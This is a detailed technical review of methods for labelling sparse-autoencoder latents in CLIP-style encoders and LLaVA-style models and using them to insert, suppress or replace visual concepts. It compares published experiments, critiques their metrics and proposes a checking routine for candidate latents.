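Kulkarni and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect to SAE latents and used each latent's best similarity as a measure of how interpretable it is. The average for the SAE on LLaVA-1.5-7b's encoder was 0.154 when one CLIP model did the labelling and 0.220 when another CLIP-like model did, so a cut-off chosen with one labelling model doesn't carry over to another. Using CLIP to label latents from CLIP's own encoder is also somewhat circular. If the encoder confuses two things, the labelling model may well confuse them too,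 which would make the label look better than it is.

CLIP-Dissect finds a word for a given latent, but someone who wants to steer needs a latent for a given word. They can find one by ranking the latents by their similarity scores in the column for that word, such as "pencil". It helps to check that "pencil" is also the best label for the top-ranked latent, since a latent for stationery could rank first if there is no latent for pencils.

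Kulkarni and colleagues' examples show that a latent's label isn't enough to predict what steering it will do. When they steered a latent that CLIP-Dissect had labelled "white wing tips", LLaVA answered "hair". A latent labelled "chocolate syrup" produced "cookie", which is close, but one labelled "toiletries" produced "strawberry". Either the label was wrong in these cases or the latent doesn't steer towards the thing it responds to, and one steered answer isn't enough to tell which.

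Later methods improve the wording of the labels. In *Describe-and-Dissect*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) use language models to describe neurons. They report that their descriptions were chosen as the best explanation more than twice as often as those of the best competing method. Even with better wording, researchers still need to test what the latent does.

### Comparing two sets of images

When labelled images are available, the most direct search compares images that contain the concept with images that don't. Joseph and colleagues split a dataset into $D_A$, where attribute $A$ is present, and $D_{\bar A}$, where it is absent. They keep every latent whose mean activation on the first set exceeds its mean on the second by more than a threshold $\tau$:

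$$F=\Bigl\{\,j\ \Big|\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}[z_j(x)]>\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\bar A}}[z_j(x)]+\tau\Bigr\}.$$

For hair colour in CelebA, $D_A$ holds the photographs of blond people and $D_{\bar A}$ holds the rest. If a latent averages 0.9 on the first set and 0.2 on the second, the difference is 0.7, so the latent passes at $\tau=0.5$ but not at $\tau=1$.

The rule returns a set of latents, which suits suppression because several latents may each represent part of a concept. For insertion, an experimenter would normally rank the latents by the difference and test the top few separately.

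For each layer, Joseph and colleagues tried values of $\tau$ from 0.000001 to 1, zero-ablated the latents each value selected, and chose the threshold by CLIP's accuracy on validation images. This step already tests the latents by intervention, but only as a set, so some of them may play no part in the result. As controls, they ablated randomly chosen latents and applied the same rule to the encoder's own neurons. The top images for the selected latents showed the target attribute, while those for the selected neurons were mixed.

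A difference in means favours latents that are active often. A latent that reaches 10 on 2% of the images in $D_A$ and is zero on the rest has a mean of 0.2 there, less than one that is always at 0.5. A latent for an unusual form of the concept can therefore fail the threshold even if it never activates on anything else. Dividing each latent's activations by its maximum on a reference set helps with differences in scale, but not with rarity.

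The rule also selects latents for anything else that differs between the sets. If most of the blond people in the photographs are women, latents for make-up or long hair will pass too. Checking accuracy on the gender task guards against the worst of this, since ablating latents that CLIP uses to classify gender should lower that accuracy. Comparing blond women with other women and blond men with other men is a cleaner solution. Comparing the same photograph with and without the concept is better still. Joseph and colleagues did this by adding a word to each image when they looked for latents that respond to written words. They also included latents whose decoder vectors pointed in a similar direction to one already selected, to catch some that the threshold had missed.

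Contrasting matched sets is the best of the three searches when suitable images exist, because the experimenter decides which differences count. Word matching is more useful for a first pass over a whole dictionary.

### Steering on a white image

A white image contains neither the bird nor the branch. If an experimenter adds a latent's decoder vector, whatever the model reports should come from that vector, apart from the influence of the prompt and the model's own tendencies. Ferrando and colleagues used this to describe latents automatically. They added the vector in the image encoder of Gemma 3 or InternVL3-14B, then prompted the model to describe the image in one sentence. The prompt stated that the image highlighted some visual element, which might be anything from a simple pattern to an abstract concept. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white ones.

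They compared these descriptions with ones that the same language model wrote from a latent's five top images. The images were either masked, leaving only the patches where the latent was active, or shown whole with a heatmap highlighting those patches. A hybrid method gave the model the top images while also steering the latent in the encoder.

They scored the descriptions with the same generated-picture test as in the layer comparison above, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate the pictures. The numbers below are AUROC, the probability that a generated picture ranks above a random photograph.

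| Basis of the description | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masked | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, heatmap | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

By this measure, steering alone is the weakest method, though in Gemma's later layer it comes close to using the masked top images. Adding steering to the top images improves the score in every case. Evidently, the steering edit provides information that the images lack, and the images help the model describe the edit.

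Random vectors scored 0.439, far below the true decoder vectors, and the decoder vectors of other latents did little better, at 0.448. The second control is more informative because it shows that not just any real dictionary direction produces a description good enough to pass. It also suggests that the practical baseline is about 0.44, not 0.5, possibly because generated pictures contain fewer incidental objects than photographs do.

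Some commonly used scores are less sensitive. Ferrando and colleagues also measured the CLIP similarity between each description and the latent's top images. The true vectors scored 0.186 and the random ones 0.179, so a CLIP score alone is little help in judging whether a description is right. Another measure used a segmentation model to mark the image regions that fit the description, then computed their overlap with the latent's active patches. The true vectors scored 0.204 on this measure and the random ones 0.149. In Gemma's middle layer, steering matched the masked top images on the same measure, with both at 0.211 over the full set of latents.

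Larger language models gave better descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues increased the size of Gemma 3's language model from 4 billion parameters to 12 billion and then 27 billion, keeping everything else fixed, including the edit. AUROC rose with each increase, so the gain came from the language model's ability to interpret the edited tokens. A latent may still do something specific even if a small model describes it vaguely.

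When shown the unedited white image, the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter models correctly described a blank white space, but the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, described a stylised bird in flight. The prompt had told it to expect something in the image. The controls show that such invented descriptions don't explain the average result, but for a single latent, the answer "bird" is weak evidence unless the model gives a different answer for the unedited image.

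### How often top images name the wrong thing

To see how often the bird-and-branch mistake occurs, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 latents in Gemma 3 for which steering most outperformed the top images on the overlap measure. They had Gemma 3 sort the descriptions into background, animal and other. With heatmaps, 125 background latents received a description of an animal. They report this as 47.7% in both their table and their text, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, the percentage they give for the same count in InternVL3. With masks, the number fell to 23, or 7.7%. The hybrid method made the mistake 116 times with heatmaps and 12 times with masks.

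Steering on a white image never made this error, but that result was almost guaranteed because the comparison uses steering's description as the reference. The 300 latents are also the most extreme of about 7,700 that were ever active, so 41.7% is not an error rate for the whole dictionary. The difference between heatmaps and masks is more trustworthy because both methods described the same latents. Masking the rest of the photograph removed most of the errors.

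Yet heatmaps do better than masks on AUROC. A likely reason is that the test can't detect this kind of mistake. If a branch latent gets the description "bird on a branch", the image generator draws a bird on a branch, the branch activates the latent, and the wrong description scores well. A high AUROC means that the description includes something the latent responds to, but it may also include much that the latent doesn't respond to.

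The more similar a latent's steered description was to the one from its top images, the better the top-image description scored on the generated-image tests. An experimenter who runs both methods can therefore accept the latents on which they agree and look more closely at the rest. Some latents have no good description by any method. When Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of the three descriptions for each latent in Gemma's middle layer and discarded those with low scores, about 5,000 of 7,690 latents remained.

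### Turning the edit back into a picture

Some visual differences, such as the difference between two kinds of tail feather, are hard to describe in words. Gu and colleagues' method, RecSAEI (Reconstructive SAE Intervention), turns the edited patch tokens back into an image, using a decoder that other researchers had trained to rebuild pictures from an encoder's patch tokens. The experimenter multiplies a latent's activation by a small or negative factor, then by a large one, and compares the two pictures. For the latent with the pale tail feathers, increasing the activation turned the tail white but didn't change the bird's pose.

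Gu and colleagues used a prediction task to test whether such pictures help. They chose 1,000 latents for each combination of dataset and encoder. For each latent, they chose five pairs of images that the encoder represented similarly but that differed strongly in how much they activated the latent. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, received some evidence about the latent and had to pick the image with the higher activation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage correct for NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and for ImageNet. DINOv3 is an image encoder trained without captions, and SigLIP 2 is trained with them.

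| Evidence about the latent | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top images and decoded edits | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and low-activating images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

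With DINOv3, adding the decoded edits to the other images raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8% on NABirds but lowered it from 76.9% to 76.2% on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, which also include a second bird dataset and a car dataset. Each accuracy was measured on 5,000 pairs, so its sampling error is about 0.6 points. The drop on ImageNet and the smallest gain could easily be due to chance, but seven gains out of eight suggest a real but modest benefit, mainly on datasets with finely divided categories.

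Low-activating images helped far more. On NABirds with DINOv3, adding them raised accuracy by 6.7 points over the top images alone. Using them takes almost no extra computation because the experimenter has already computed the activations.

Written descriptions lost some of the information in the images. In a smaller run with 200 latents, GPT-5.6-Terra chose correctly 72.9% of the time when it saw all the images, but 67.1% of the time when it had only a sentence based on them. The descriptions' CLIP scores stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 whatever evidence they were based on, which fits the weak result for CLIP scores in Ferrando and colleagues' controls.

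The decoded pictures also call for some caution. Gu and colleagues fed them back into the encoder and checked whether the edited latent had moved in the intended direction. Single patch latents had done so in only 64.4% of cases. In the other cases, the picture may not show what the latent represents, either because the SAE direction is imprecise or because the decoder rendered it poorly.

### Tracing a CLS latent to the patches

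The picture decoder uses only patch tokens, so editing the final CLS token changes nothing in the picture. To interpret a latent from an SAE on the CLS token, Gu and colleagues look for the patch latents that feed it, one layer earlier. Let $y_c$ be the activation of the CLS latent and $h_p$ the token at patch $p$. The gradient $g_p=\nabla_{h_p}y_c$ gives the direction in which a small change to that token would raise $y_c$ fastest. Its product with the decoder vector of patch latent $k$,

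$$q_{p,k}=g_p^{\top}w_k,$$

estimates how much $y_c$ would change if latent $k$ rose by one unit at that patch. The method multiplies this by the latent's activation there and adds up the absolute values over a set of influential patches:

$$\sigma_k=\sum_{p}\bigl|z_{p,k}\,q_{p,k}\bigr|.$$

The patch latents with the highest $\sigma_k$ are both present in the image and influential. Gu and colleagues then move each chosen patch along $\sum_k q_{p,k}w_k$, the sum of those latents' decoder vectors weighted by their influence, and decode the result. For one CLS latent, this gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

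Choosing patch latents by activation as well as sensitivity makes a large difference. When 128 were chosen by sensitivity alone, 96% of them were inactive throughout the selected patches, so the edit added things the image didn't contain. Following the raw gradient was even worse. It changed the CLS latent a great deal inside the encoder, but at higher strengths the decoded picture became incoherent and the latent's activation on it dropped below its starting value. With patch latents chosen by both criteria, the CLS latent moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases after decoding and re-encoding.

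The list of contributing patch latents can be informative, since some respond to colour and others to shape, but the top entry is often uninformative. In three CLS latents that Gu and colleagues broke down, the top entry was the same patch latent, which is most active on the background when an object is present. It matters for detecting that there is a bird, but it doesn't help to identify which property of the bird the CLS latent represents.

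### A checking routine

The steps below combine the tests that held up best. They need a few hundred images and no special tools apart from the SAE and the model to be steered.

1. Collect about ten candidates. Use matched image sets if they exist, or rank the latents by their similarity to the concept's name. Set aside some images for the later steps.

2. For each candidate, look at the top images with a map of the active patches, next to similar-looking images on which the latent is inactive. Write down every explanation that fits. For the bird and the branch, that would be "bird", "branch" and "bird on a branch".

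3. Find images that separate the explanations, such as bare branches and birds in flight, and compare the activations. If the latent responds equally to both, it is too broad to steer with precisely.

4. Have someone who knows only the description predict which of two similar images activates the latent more. Over 20 pairs, guessing gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

5. Run the white-image test on the model that will be steered, using the strength chosen on other latents. Record the answer with no edit first, then with the latent's decoder vector, then with ten random vectors of the same length and the decoder vectors of ten other latents. The concept should appear with the right vector and rarely with any of the others.

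6. Repeat the edit on the photographs set aside at the start, because a latent that works on a blank image may do little when a real scene competes with it. For insertion, use photographs without the concept. For suppression, use photographs that contain it, and check that the model mentions it before the edit.

A candidate that passes the first four steps and fails the fifth may still be useful for detecting the concept in images, but not for steering. One that fails the early steps and passes the last two can be used for steering under a new name, based on the model's output when the latent is raised.

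## Changing what a LLaVA-style model describes

After a latent passes these checks, an experimenter can try it on ordinary requests. Pach and colleagues did this in LLaVA-1.5-7b by clamping one latent at a time in the layer-22 Matryoshka SAE that contains the pencil latent.

### Pencils, knives and laptops

In the pencil experiment, LLaVA's unsteered love poem mentioned the colour white, which presumably came from the blank image. As Pach and colleagues raised the latent, the poem took on attributes of pencils while still reflecting the request, and at the highest strengths it mentioned only pencils. The steering strength therefore controls how much the request and the added concept each influence the answer.

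The poem is a slightly odd test because the request doesn't ask about the image. Neither does the request in a second set of examples, where Pach and colleagues asked for the title of a scientific article and raised latents for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows. The titles used elements of the pictures that most activate each latent. Editing the image tokens can therefore affect text that doesn't need to describe an image, which matters to anyone who leaves such an edit on for a whole conversation.

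Pach and colleagues tested suppression on two photographs, one of a cutting board with knives and strawberries and the other of a laptop next to a holder full of pencils. Without an edit, LLaVA listed all of these objects. When they clamped the knife latent to progressively lower values, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them. When they did the same with the laptop latent, LLaVA first called the laptop a computer monitor and then left it out. LLaVA continued to describe the wooden board, the strawberries and the pencil holder.

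The intermediate stage is probably to be expected if other latents hold part of the concept. Once the laptop latent is low enough, the tokens may still indicate a screen on a desk, which could reasonably be called a "monitor". A negative clamp that is too weak can therefore replace a true description with a false one, and a test that only checks whether the word "laptop" is gone would count that as a success.

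### The one-word test

To measure insertion on more than a few examples, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA, "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word." They then clamped a latent to 100 and asked again. They used CLIP to compare each answer with the 16 images that most activate the latent. If those images show pencils, the answer "pencil" should score higher than "white".

They ran the test on the white image with the first 1,000 latents, and on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with only the first 10. For comparison, they measured the average similarity between ImageNet pictures and the names of their own classes (0.283), which they call the upper bound, and between pictures and randomly chosen class names (0.185), which they call the lower bound.

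| | White image, 1,000 latents | ImageNet images, 10 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity without steering | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Similarity with steering | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Gain relative to the unsteered score | 22% | 25% |
| Gain as a share of the range between the bounds | 48% | 53% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Pach and colleagues report a relative gain of 22% within the range between the bounds, but these are two different calculations. The 22% is the gain divided by the unsteered score:

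$$\frac{0.259-0.212}{0.212}\approx 0.22.$$

Dividing the same gain by the range gives

$$\frac{0.259-0.212}{0.283-0.185}=\frac{0.047}{0.098}\approx 0.48.$$

The second figure is more useful because CLIP similarities between pictures and words occupy a narrow band. Even a very bad answer would not realistically score zero, so a percentage of the raw score makes the effect look smaller than it is. On the second figure's scale, steering moved the average answer from about 28% of the way up the range to about 76%.

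The bounds are averages, so single answers can fall outside them. The unsteered answers score above the lower bound. This may be because LLaVA's one-word answers are more general than ImageNet's class names, and a general word fits unrelated pictures slightly better than a specific wrong one.

The choice of latents is a bigger limitation. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first latents belong to the innermost group and tend to represent broad properties. Pach and colleagues saw this in another Matryoshka SAE, trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The images that activated a given latent were more similar to each other in later groups, with the average similarity score rising from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. The first 1,000 latents of the LLaVA SAE are therefore unlikely to be typical of all 65,536, and the result on real photographs depends on only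 ten of them.

The test also detects imprecise steering poorly. Pach and colleagues mention a golden retriever latent that can make LLaVA talk about any kind of dog. They suggest that the SAE separates breeds that the language model may not distinguish, or that the language model is imperfectly aligned with the encoder. In the one-word test, the answer "dog" would still score well against pictures of golden retrievers.

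If LLaVA gives the one-word answer "pencil" for a photograph of a street, the score doesn't measure whether it could still describe the street. The test only raises latents, so it gives no suppression rate. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that some latents have no effect, but an average doesn't show how many.

### Success rates for longer answers

The NeurIPS conference version of the paper fills some of these gaps with an experiment on 100 latents. To test insertion, Pach and colleagues raised each latent and gave LLaVA ten varied requests, such as proposing a maths problem or inventing a holiday. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the concept appeared and whether the answer still fulfilled the request. To test suppression, they set the latent to a negative value and asked LLaVA to describe images. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the concept was gone and whether LLaVA still described unrelated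 images correctly.

They ran the same tests with a difference-in-means vector, which is the mean activation on one set of examples minus the mean on another. The table gives the percentage of outputs that met each criterion.

| | SAE latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: concept appeared | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Insertion: request followed | 85.8 | 66.2 |
| Insertion: both | 42.4 | 35.8 |
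| Suppression: concept removed | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Suppression: unrelated concept kept | 81.4 | 38.7 |
| Suppression: both | 52.5 | 33.3 |

SAE edits fully succeeded in 42.4% of insertions and 52.5% of suppressions. The most common problem was that the edit did too little. In just over half of the insertion attempts, the concept never appeared. When it did appear, the answer also followed the request 87% of the time (42.4 divided by 48.7), compared with 67% for difference in means.

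The SAE edits did better only at preserving what they weren't meant to change. Difference in means inserted the concept slightly more often and removed it equally often. Its vectors may have been too strong, since a weaker edit would probably have done less damage but also inserted the concept less often. Each method was tested at only one strength, and a fair comparison would measure insertion and damage for both methods across a range of strengths.

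Another limit of the suppression test is that it checks descriptions of unrelated images but not of the other objects in the same photograph. LLaVA still mentioned the strawberries in the cutting board example, which is encouraging, but these rates don't measure how often that happens.

### An encoder trained to be sparse

The SAEs in this work fail to reproduce part of each token, and their latents have no labels. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by training the encoder itself to produce a sparse vector, so it needs no separate SAE.

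The method makes two changes to CLIP's ordinary training. The final projection outputs 55,296 numbers, 72 times the usual 768, and a ReLU after it sets negative numbers to zero. Training is otherwise the usual contrastive procedure on image-text pairs, with no reconstruction loss or activation penalty.

This is enough to make the vectors sparse partly because two vectors without negative entries can only have a cosine similarity of zero if no entry is active in both. Training lowers the similarity of non-matching pairs, so it pushes unrelated images and texts to use different entries. In small trial runs, Qin and colleagues found that the extra width improved accuracy only when combined with the ReLU. They also tried a TopK step and a penalty on total activation. Both made the vectors sparse from the start of training and led to lower accuracy, whereas the ReLU let sparsity develop gradually.

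They then trained full-size models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The sparser of two versions had an average of 344 active entries per ImageNet image. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 77.0%, against 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison, and both averaged 75.1% over six image-classification benchmarks. The sparse model was worse at matching images with captions, ranking the right image first for 41.8% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues think this is because it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things.

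The entries of this vector serve as latents. Because the text encoder learned to use the same entries, most of them respond to both images and words, unlike the latents other researchers found by training SAEs on a finished CLIP model's shared space. To find the latent for "cat", an experimenter can enter the word into the text encoder and see which latents are most active. This replaces the searches through top images. Some latents are still mixed, such as one that responds to both dog roses and rose hips.

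To test steering, Qin and colleagues connected the sparser encoder to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through a small two-layer adapter. They trained the adapter alone, then the adapter and the language model together. The combined model performed about as well as one built on ordinary CLIP on four sets of questions about images. They then steered it by editing latents just before the adapter.

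Their main experiment uses all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they found the K latents that the correct label's name most activates in the text encoder and set them to zero. They also picked another ImageNet label at random, found its top K latents in the same way, and set those to a fixed steering strength. If the image showed a dog and the random label was "teapot", they would zero the dog latents and raise the teapot latents. They then asked the model to name the main subject in a short answer, and used SBERT, a sentence-embedding model, to measure how similar the answer was to each label.

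The edits moved the answers away from the correct label and towards the random one. The shift away from the correct label grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents edited and the strength of the new concept. The shift towards the random label also grew, but only up to a point. At high strengths, editing more latents sharply increased the share of abnormally long responses, which Qin and colleagues treat as a sign that the output has broken down. They recommend a strength of 2 with only one or two latents.

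The experiment makes both edits at once, so it is better evidence about replacing a concept than about suppressing one. It set the dog latents to zero at every strength of the teapot latents, yet the answers moved further from "dog" as that strength rose. At least part of the apparent suppression must therefore come from the teapot displacing the dog in a short answer, or from the output breaking down, which also lowers its similarity to the correct label. Zeroing the correct label's latents without raising any others would separate these effects.

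Qin and colleagues also show one example of each edit. Raising the cat latents made the model answer with a cat instead of a dog. Setting the latents for "password" to zero kept that concept out of the answer, and they suggest using this kind of edit for security.

This approach requires training CLIP from scratch, so it can't repair an existing encoder. The wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the extra parameters or the sparsity explain the model's good results. The language model was also trained on the sparse vectors, which gave it an advantage over LLaVA, which had not received tokens edited by its SAE until Pach and colleagues steered it.

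### Borrowing the language model's dictionary

Named latents can also come from an SAE that somebody has already labelled. Researchers have published large SAEs for several language models, and Neuronpedia, a public website, has a short description of what each latent responds to in text. But in a LLaVA-style model, the image tokens that reach the language model aren't much like the text those SAEs were trained on, so the descriptions aren't reliable for images.

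Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, train the projector to close that gap. They call the method VISTA. The image encoder, the language model and its SAEs all stay fixed. The projector learns from the usual error in predicting answers, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, plus a term for how badly the language model's SAEs reconstruct the image tokens:

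$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\lVert \text{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $e^l$ is the image tokens at layer $l$ of the language model, and $M$ is the set of layers where the second term applies. Kravets and colleagues use the first five layers. A low value of the second term means the SAE can reconstruct the image tokens from the same decoder vectors it uses for text.

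Kravets and colleagues also test whether the labels fit the image. They take the three most active latents at each layer and show their labels to another model together with the image. The image counts as a match if at least one label names something visible. With DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the extra term roughly tripled the match rate on average. The rate was 0.63 on images like those used in training and 0.58 on 500 others from DomainNet, which include sketches, paintings and clip art.

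So the alignment holds up fairly well when the visual style changes. The criterion is lenient, though, since only one of three descriptions has to fit, and at a rate of 0.63 more than a third of the images still fail it. The labels are much better than before the extra training, but anyone who wants to steer with one should still check it on images.

In ordinary training, image tokens came to resemble text tokens only in the last layers of the language model with Gemma models, and never did with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the SAE term made them resemble text tokens from the first layer in both cases.

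### Removing or replacing one object

VISTA edits the image tokens inside the language model. To remove a cat, Kravets and colleagues subtract 10 times the cat latent's decoder vector from the patches where the cat is. To replace it with a dog, they add 10 times the dog vector to the same patches. They do this in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama.

In one example, the model originally described a cat sitting on a couch with a pillow. After the replacement, it described a dog on the couch with the pillow. After the removal, it described a person on the couch in a white shirt and a red scarf, though no such person was in the picture. Kravets and colleagues explain that removal leaves altered tokens for the language model to interpret, without filling in what was behind the cat, whereas replacement gives the model something coherent to describe.

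A larger test used 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with boxes drawn around the objects. In each photograph, the patches inside one object's box were edited. A language model then scored each description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description also contained new details that weren't in the image, and 2 if it worked without them. When the edit was meant to replace an object, it also counted as a failure if the description still included the original.

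The table gives the number of images with scores of 2, 1 and 0, followed by the mean score. All the VISTA results here use Gemma-2-2B. PatchSAE is an SAE that Lim and colleagues (2025) trained on CLIP's patch tokens. Kravets and colleagues adapted it for steering.

| Method and encoder | Removal: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean | Replacement: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA, DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
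| VISTA, CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |
| Same edit without SAE training, DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |
| Pach et al.'s method, CLIP, all patches | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
| Pach et al.'s method, CLIP, object's patches | 24 / 23 / 53 | 0.71 | 23 / 14 / 63 | 0.60 |
| PatchSAE, CLIP, object's patches | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |

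Kravets and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of 35% in removal and 47% in replacement over the best method that edits the image encoder. These percentages compare mean scores (1.43 against 1.06 for removal, and 1.46 against 0.99 for replacement). For removal, the gap comes from how often the descriptions included invented content. VISTA made the object disappear from 96 descriptions, and Pach and colleagues' method, applied to all patches, from 95, but VISTA did so without inventing anything in 47 cases and the older method in 11.

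Restricting the older method to the object's patches raised that number to 24, but 53 descriptions still mentioned the object. This may be because attention had already copied information about the object into other patches.

The comparison changes several things at once, including the encoder. VISTA's good results come from DINOv2, while all the older methods use CLIP. With CLIP, VISTA did worse than all of them in both tasks. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to how well each encoder keeps information about an object in that object's patches. With Gemma-2-2B, the patch that most activated a latent was inside the bounding box of the object the latent describes in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2 but only 20.1% for CLIP. If the patch that most activates the cat latent usually lies outside the cat, editing the cat's patches is unlikely to have much effect.

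DINOv2 isn't enough on its own either, since the same edit scored 0.22 and 0.06 when the projector was trained without the SAE term. The evidence supports using DINOv2 and the SAE term together. It doesn't show that editing inside the language model is better than editing the encoder, because nobody in this experiment steered DINOv2 with its own SAE.

Kravets and colleagues describe the older method as using SAEs trained on CLIP's global tokens, which summarize the whole image, but Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA with their SAE for individual tokens. If the experiment applied a global-token SAE to individual patches, it put the older method at a disadvantage.

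VISTA with DINOv2 worked about as well with other language models. The mean scores were 1.46 and 1.49 with Gemma-2-9B, and 1.29 and 1.56 with Llama 3.1 8B. Kravets and colleagues also steered towards more abstract ideas by editing the patches that cover an animal. When asked whether a dog playing with a football was happy, the model answered yes before they added a latent for sadness and no afterwards. Latents for sleep and danger reversed the answers to similar questions. These are single examples of questions with two possible answers, so they provide little evidence about reliability. But a purely visual latent for danger would be hard to find, because danger can look like almost anything.

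The extra training term has mixed effects on the model's general ability. On GQA, a set of questions about the contents of scenes, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.1% for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, but rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for DINOv2 with Llama. For CLIP with Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. Training takes 200 to 290 GPU hours, far less than training a new encoder, but it produces a new vision-language model rather than editing an existing one.

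### Image tokens or text tokens

VISTA adds vectors inside the language model, so it could work by making the word "dog" more likely without changing how the model interprets the picture. Kravets and colleagues tested this by adding the same vector, dog minus cat, in different places. All three runs used the same request, either with or without the photograph of the cat on the couch.

When the vector was applied to the image tokens, the model generated "A dog sitting on a couch with a pillow". When it was applied to the text tokens, the model described a dog running in a park if there was no image, and generated "The dog is playing in the grass with a cat next to it" if the image was present.

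The run without an image doesn't prove much, because a model that never received the photograph has no information about the couch. The last run is more useful because the model had the same photograph and the same vector, yet the cat remained and grass replaced the couch. This fits the idea that editing selected image tokens changes one object in a scene, while editing the text tokens changes what the model tends to write about. Kravets and colleagues call the comparison direct causal evidence, which is too strong for a single photograph. They could have run it on all 100 COCO images with the same scoring. The comparison also leaves out ordinary prompting, such as telling the model to describe the cat as a dog.

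### Early and late layers

Insertion and suppression may also work best at different depths. *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment* (2026) introduces the Joint Sparse Autoencoder, which breaks down visual and language activations into a shared set of latents. Applied to LLaVA, it found strongly correlated pairs of visual and language units that form groups for concepts such as food and animals. Intervening on these groups in both directions showed that those in early layers were necessary for connecting language with the image's content, while those in later layers were increasingly sufficient to steer what the model wrote.

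A group is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when researchers switch the group off, and sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour. Roughly, then, suppression should work best in early layers and insertion in later ones. This may be because an early ablation removes a concept before later layers spread it to other tokens, while an early insertion has to persist through all the processing that follows.

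Results from the other experiments only partly support this. Pach and colleagues edited tokens before the language model processed them, and they removed a concept more often (64.4%) than they inserted one (48.7%). VISTA's edits in the first few layers removed the object from 96 of 100 descriptions and replaced it in 87. But both experiments used different success criteria for insertion and suppression, and if only descriptions without invented content count, VISTA was better at replacement. VISTA's projector was also trained to make image tokens resemble text in the early layers, which may be why early insertion worked there. For an ordinary LLaVA model, it makes sense to search for the best layer separately for each kind of edit.

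## How many latents can steer

Pach and colleagues tested longer answers with only 100 of the 65,536 latents in their SAE. To find out how many of an SAE's latents are usable, researchers need a score that can be calculated automatically for thousands of them. Joseph and colleagues introduced one for CLIP in April 2025, and Kulkarni and colleagues introduced another for LLaVA at CVPR 2026. By both scores, only a minority of latents steer well, but how many depends heavily on the cut-off.

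### Probabilities over 5,000 words

Joseph and colleagues compare each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words instead of a short list of classes. A softmax function converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. They then clamp the latent on every patch, run the image again and compare the two sets of probabilities. The steerability of latent $j$ is the squared change, summed over the words and averaged over the images:

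$$S_j=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal{I}}\ \sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\bigl(\tilde{P}_I(v)-P_I(v)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $P_I(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $I$ before the edit, and $\tilde{P}_I(v)$ is its probability afterwards. The published formula leaves the sum over words implicit.

Because of the squares, a latent scores higher when it concentrates probability on fewer words. In the examples below, every word starts with almost no probability, and the edit moves all the probability to the words listed.

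| Words that gain probability | Total gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "dragon" 1.0 | 1 | 1² = 1 |
| "dragon" 0.8, two others 0.1 each | 1 | 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66 |
| "couch" 0.5, "sofa" 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Five words, 0.2 each | 1 | 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 |
| Ten words, 0.1 each | 1 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 |

Without the squares, all five latents would look the same. With them, a latent that promotes $n$ words equally scores $1/n$.

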